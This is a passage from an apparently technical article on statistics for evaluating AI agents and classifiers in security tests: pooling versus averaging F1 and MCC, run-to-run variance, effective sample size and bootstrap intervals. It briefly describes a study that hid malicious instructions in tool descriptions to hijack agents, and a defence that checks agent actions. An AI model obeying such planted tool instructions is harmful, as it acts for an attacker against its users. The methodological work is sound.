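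In one example, a text classifier was tested in four folds on 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive. Its F1 was 69% when averaged over the folds, 73% when calculated from average precision and recall, and 58% when calculated from pooled counts. In another example, the classifier answered "no" to everything in one fold. The pooled F1 was 77%, while the mean F1 was 67% if that fold was scored as zero and 89% if it was left out.

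Forman and Scholz then simulated a classifier with a known F1 of 80% in a million ten-fold tests, each on 1,000 cases. Only pooling was almost free of bias. When positives were so rare that some folds got no "yes" answers, counting those folds as zero made the average too low and skipping them made it too high. Even without such folds, the averaged F1 was slightly too low, because F1 rises steeply with the first few true positives and more slowly after that. An unlucky fold therefore lowers the average more than a lucky one raises it.

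They warn that averaging with zeros favours methods that raise more false alarms, because a cautious classifier is more likely to get a zero in some fold. It penalises agents that answer "no" when they lack evidence in the same way.

The argument about the shape of F1 also applies to repeated runs. But every run uses the same cases, so pooling ten runs adds no new ones, whereas pooling ten folds covers ten times as many cases as one fold.

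The three methods also give different results on security data. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Hannan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether labelled examples in the prompt help a language model recognise vulnerable code. One of its selection strategies chooses examples the model previously got wrong. With this strategy, the small model Gemma-3-4b-it had a mean F1 of 0.34 over five runs on PrimeVul, a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless samples. The mean precision of 0.726 and mean recall of 0.437 have a harmonic mean of 0.55. The mean recall and accuracy imply a pooled F1 of about 0.47.

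These scores are far apart because the standard deviation of recall was 0.459, so the model must have flagged most of the vulnerable code in some runs and very little in others. On average, the model was barely better than chance, since its mean accuracy was 51.6% and the pooled MCC works out at about 0.03.

Pooling is less suitable here than in the three-run example. Each run used a different random seed, which affected the examples the model saw throughout the run. A developer would deploy one set of examples rather than a mixture of five, and would want to know how good or bad a single set can be. When a setting affects all the answers in a run, the scores of the individual runs are more informative than any combined score.

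### How much results vary between runs

The largest of these studies of run-to-run variation, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, covers programming rather than security. It combined three models with two agent programs and ran each of the six agents ten times on 500 software repair tasks, at two temperature settings. Depending on the configuration, the best run solved 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points more of the tasks than the worst run. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B in one of the agent programs solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks.

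Most runs diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file and produced a faulty repair, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. With that much variation, an evaluator needs about 9 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the 5% significance level, and 36 runs of each to detect a difference of 1 point.

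Security test sets are often much smaller, which makes single runs less reliable. The standard deviation of a success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. If answers to 20 incidents varied as much as answers to these 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs would be 7.5 points. A 5-point lead in a single run could then easily arise by chance.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured how much of the variation in correctness comes from the questions and how much from the agent. They ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. Their measure is the intraclass correlation,

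ρ = between-question variance / (between-question variance + within-question variance)

ρ is 1 if the agent gets the same questions right in every run, and 0 if every question has the same chance of a right answer in every run. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps, ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model and the difficulty level. On FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71.

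Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting ρ next to accuracy and treat a higher value as a sign of reliability. But ρ also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every question has a ρ of 0, while an agent that always answers "yes" has a ρ of 1 on any set with both classes. In tests by Hannan and colleagues, the model Qwen2.5-Coder called every sample vulnerable in every run on several balanced sets, so its F1 was 0.667 with a standard deviation of zero.

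### Three runs of 20 incidents are not 60 incidents

The main use of ρ is to show how much information repeated runs add. With n incidents and k runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

between-incident variance / n + within-incident variance / (nk)

More runs reduce only the second term. Substituting ρ shows that the average is as precise as one from this number of independent incidents:

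effective size = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table gives the effective size for 20 incidents.

| ρ | 3 runs | 10 runs | Limit with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 200 | none |
| 0.3 | 37.5 | 54 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A ρ of 0.5 is realistic. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the coding tasks in its better agent program, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. Squaring both gives the variances, and the observed variance is about half the variance for equally hard tasks. ρ is one minus that ratio, or about 0.5. Three runs on each of 20 incidents would then give as much information as one run on each of 30 incidents, and more runs could not raise that equivalent above 40 incidents.

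Ignoring the correlation can make results look far more certain than they are. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the variance correctly, but they also give a standard error formula that treats every run of every question as independent. On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time. With 64 runs per question, their formula gives a 95% interval of about ±2.4 percentage points. With their measured ρ of 0.629, the 1,664 answers have an effective sample size of 41, and the interval widens to about ±15 points.

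The narrow interval would suit a claim about these 26 questions only, while the wide one applies to new questions of the same kind, which is normally what a benchmark is for. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) make the same distinction for medical data in *Model validation in machine learning*. If the claim is about new people, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are still only 30 independent units. The paper also warns that the spread between cross-validation folds is not an uncertainty interval. The spread between an agent's runs is not one either, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of incidents.

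For a fixed total number of runs, it is therefore better to add incidents than to repeat each one more often. At a ρ of 0.5, running 60 incidents once each gives twice the effective sample size of running 20 incidents three times each. However, staging an attack takes far more work than rerunning an agent, and a single run per incident cannot show how often the agent's judgement changes between runs.

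The formula applies to averages such as accuracy, and to recall if n counts only the positive incidents and ρ is measured on them. The three-run example has two positive incidents, so the six answers on them amount to only three independent ones at a ρ of 0.5. F1 and the MCC need another method because they are not averages of this kind.

### Intervals for F1 and the MCC

One such method is the bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new test sets by resampling the existing one. To respect the correlation between runs, the evaluator resamples whole incidents:

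1. Draw as many incidents as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs of each drawn incident together.
3. Combine the runs by the rule used for the reported score, such as pooling or voting, and calculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two agents, the evaluator scores both on the same drawn incidents and records the difference. This removes the variation caused by some draws being harder than others.

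In the three-run example, 12% of such draws would contain neither attack, so F1 would be calculated with no positives to find and the MCC would be undefined. Drawing positives and negatives separately avoids this by keeping the prevalence at 10%. Over all possible draws of this kind, the 95% interval is 0.33 to 0.80 for the pooled F1 of 0.55, and 0.26 to 0.80 for the pooled MCC of 0.50. These intervals are wide but probably still too narrow, because they rest on two attacks and resampling cannot show how the agent would do on a third.

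Large-sample formulas are quicker than resampling but less reliable on small test sets. In *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024) derived confidence intervals for the MCC from the approximate normal distribution of the four counts. They also tried Fisher's z, a transformation that stretches the scale near −1 and 1, where the distribution of MCC estimates is most skewed. They simulated a million test sets for each of several conditions and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

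With 50 cases, 10% positives and a true MCC of 0.8, the simple interval contained the true value only 86% of the time. The Fisher z interval contained it 94% of the time, but that figure leaves out 11% of the simulated sets, mostly those where the classifier made no errors, because an MCC of 1 has an infinite z. With 500 cases, both intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

Itaya and colleagues also tested the standard textbook interval for correlations, which assumes normally distributed data. For a true MCC of 0.8 and 10% positives, it contained the true value only 62% of the time with 50 cases and 58% with 10,000. General statistics software may offer this interval, so evaluators should check the software's formula before using its interval for the MCC.

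Their simulations do not go below 50 cases or 10% positives, and they assume independent cases. Twenty incidents with two attacks are too few, and entering 60 pooled answers would break the independence assumption. The formulas also use each outcome's observed share as its probability, so if an agent raised no false alarms in the test, the probability of one is set to zero and the interval is too narrow.

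Itaya and colleagues applied their method for comparing classifiers to a published study that had claimed an improvement in recognising enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. On the test set of 200 positives and 200 negatives, the new classifier's lead in MCC over one earlier method, EnhancerPred, was not statistically significant. The study had not published which cases each classifier got wrong, so Itaya and colleagues had to repeat the calculation for every possible overlap between the two classifiers' errors.

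### How three security studies report repeated runs

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, hid malicious instructions in the descriptions of tools offered to agents. They ran 32 attacks five times on each of eight models and checked the test computer for traces of success. They report mean attack success rates without standard deviations or intervals. The mean of a rate over runs of equal size equals the pooled rate, so averaging the runs does not distort the result here.

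The problem is in the overall figure for each model, which is the plain mean of six category rates. Since 32 attacks cannot be divided equally among six categories, that mean generally differs from the share of all 160 runs in which the attack succeeded.

Some of the printed rates also do not fit the stated number of runs. A rate of 0.98 needs at least 40 runs, because a single failure in fewer runs would give a lower rate. Five of the six categories show a rate of 0.98 for at least one model, which would take at least 200 runs in those categories alone. In a second table, which splits the attacks by method, most rates below 0.99 are multiples of 1/16, such as 0.813 and 0.875. That suggests each attack received one verdict instead of an average over five runs, but Liu and colleagues do not describe a rule for reaching that verdict. Publishing the counts would have settled both questions.

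Hannan and colleagues' main table reports means over five runs for two models and a single run for GPT-5-mini, with a dash for any score that was undefined in at least one run. It omits the standard deviations because, they say, these were minimal. A second table, on variants of one method, includes them and repeats the PrimeVul result, in which recall had a standard deviation of 0.459. Readers of the main table alone would not know that recall varied this much between runs.

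The treatment of undefined scores also changes between the tables. In one row of the second, Gemma has a mean precision of 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.707. These figures can only come from two runs, one with a precision of 0 and the other with a precision of 1. In the other three runs the model presumably never answered "yes", which leaves precision undefined. The mean F1 in the same row, 0.003, is consistent with an average over all five runs that counts F1 as zero when a run found nothing. By the main table's rule, the precision should have been a dash. A reader could take the printed value to mean that Gemma is right half the time it answers "yes", although it found only one vulnerable sample in five runs.

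*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence that checks every action an agent proposes before it is carried out, has the most careful rules. For each rate, it records the numerator and the numbers of valid cases, invalid cases and technical failures. It reports a rate with no eligible cases as "N/A", never as zero. It leaves a figure out of the main tables if more than 5% of the cases behind it failed for technical reasons. When several attacks share a task, it resamples the whole task.

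Li and colleagues could have used this method more in their published tables. Their main results have no intervals, and their comparison of the defence's components rests on one run at temperature zero. They call this deterministic, but temperature zero does not guarantee identical runs. They do give an interval for one small test, in which an attacker who could adapt to the defence failed on all 30 targets. The attacker's true success rate could be as high as 11.4%.

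### What a report should state

Evaluators need a rule for invalid answers as well as for undefined scores. Suppose the agent in the three-run example had timed out on both attacks in its third run instead of answering "no". If the evaluator excludes the two timeouts, the pooled counts have one false negative instead of three, and F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.67. Mustahsan and colleagues count failed runs as wrong answers, which would keep F1 at 0.55 here. On a harmless incident, however, that rule would record a false alarm when the agent had raised none. If the team would treat a missing answer as a "no", the evaluator should count it as a "no" for both attacks and harmless incidents.

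A reader can check and reuse the scores of a repeated evaluation if the report includes:

- the four counts for every run, and preferably every answer to every incident, since a vote cannot be reconstructed from the counts alone
- the prevalence, and how many separate positive incidents it represents
- the class for which F1 was calculated, or the formula if it is a macro F1
- the number of invalid answers in each class and how they entered the counts
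- the value given to undefined scores, or the number of runs left out because of them
- the rule for combining runs, including what happens when a vote is tied
- an interval, with the unit that was resampled and the number of runs behind it

For the three-run example, the summary could be: "The test set had 20 incidents, 2 of them successful attacks, and the agent judged each one three times with no invalid answers. The F1 for 'attack succeeded' was 0.55 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.80) and the MCC was 0.50 (0.26 to 0.80), both calculated from pooled counts (3 TP, 3 FN, 2 FP, 52 TN). For the intervals, we resampled whole incidents, separately for successful attacks and other incidents."
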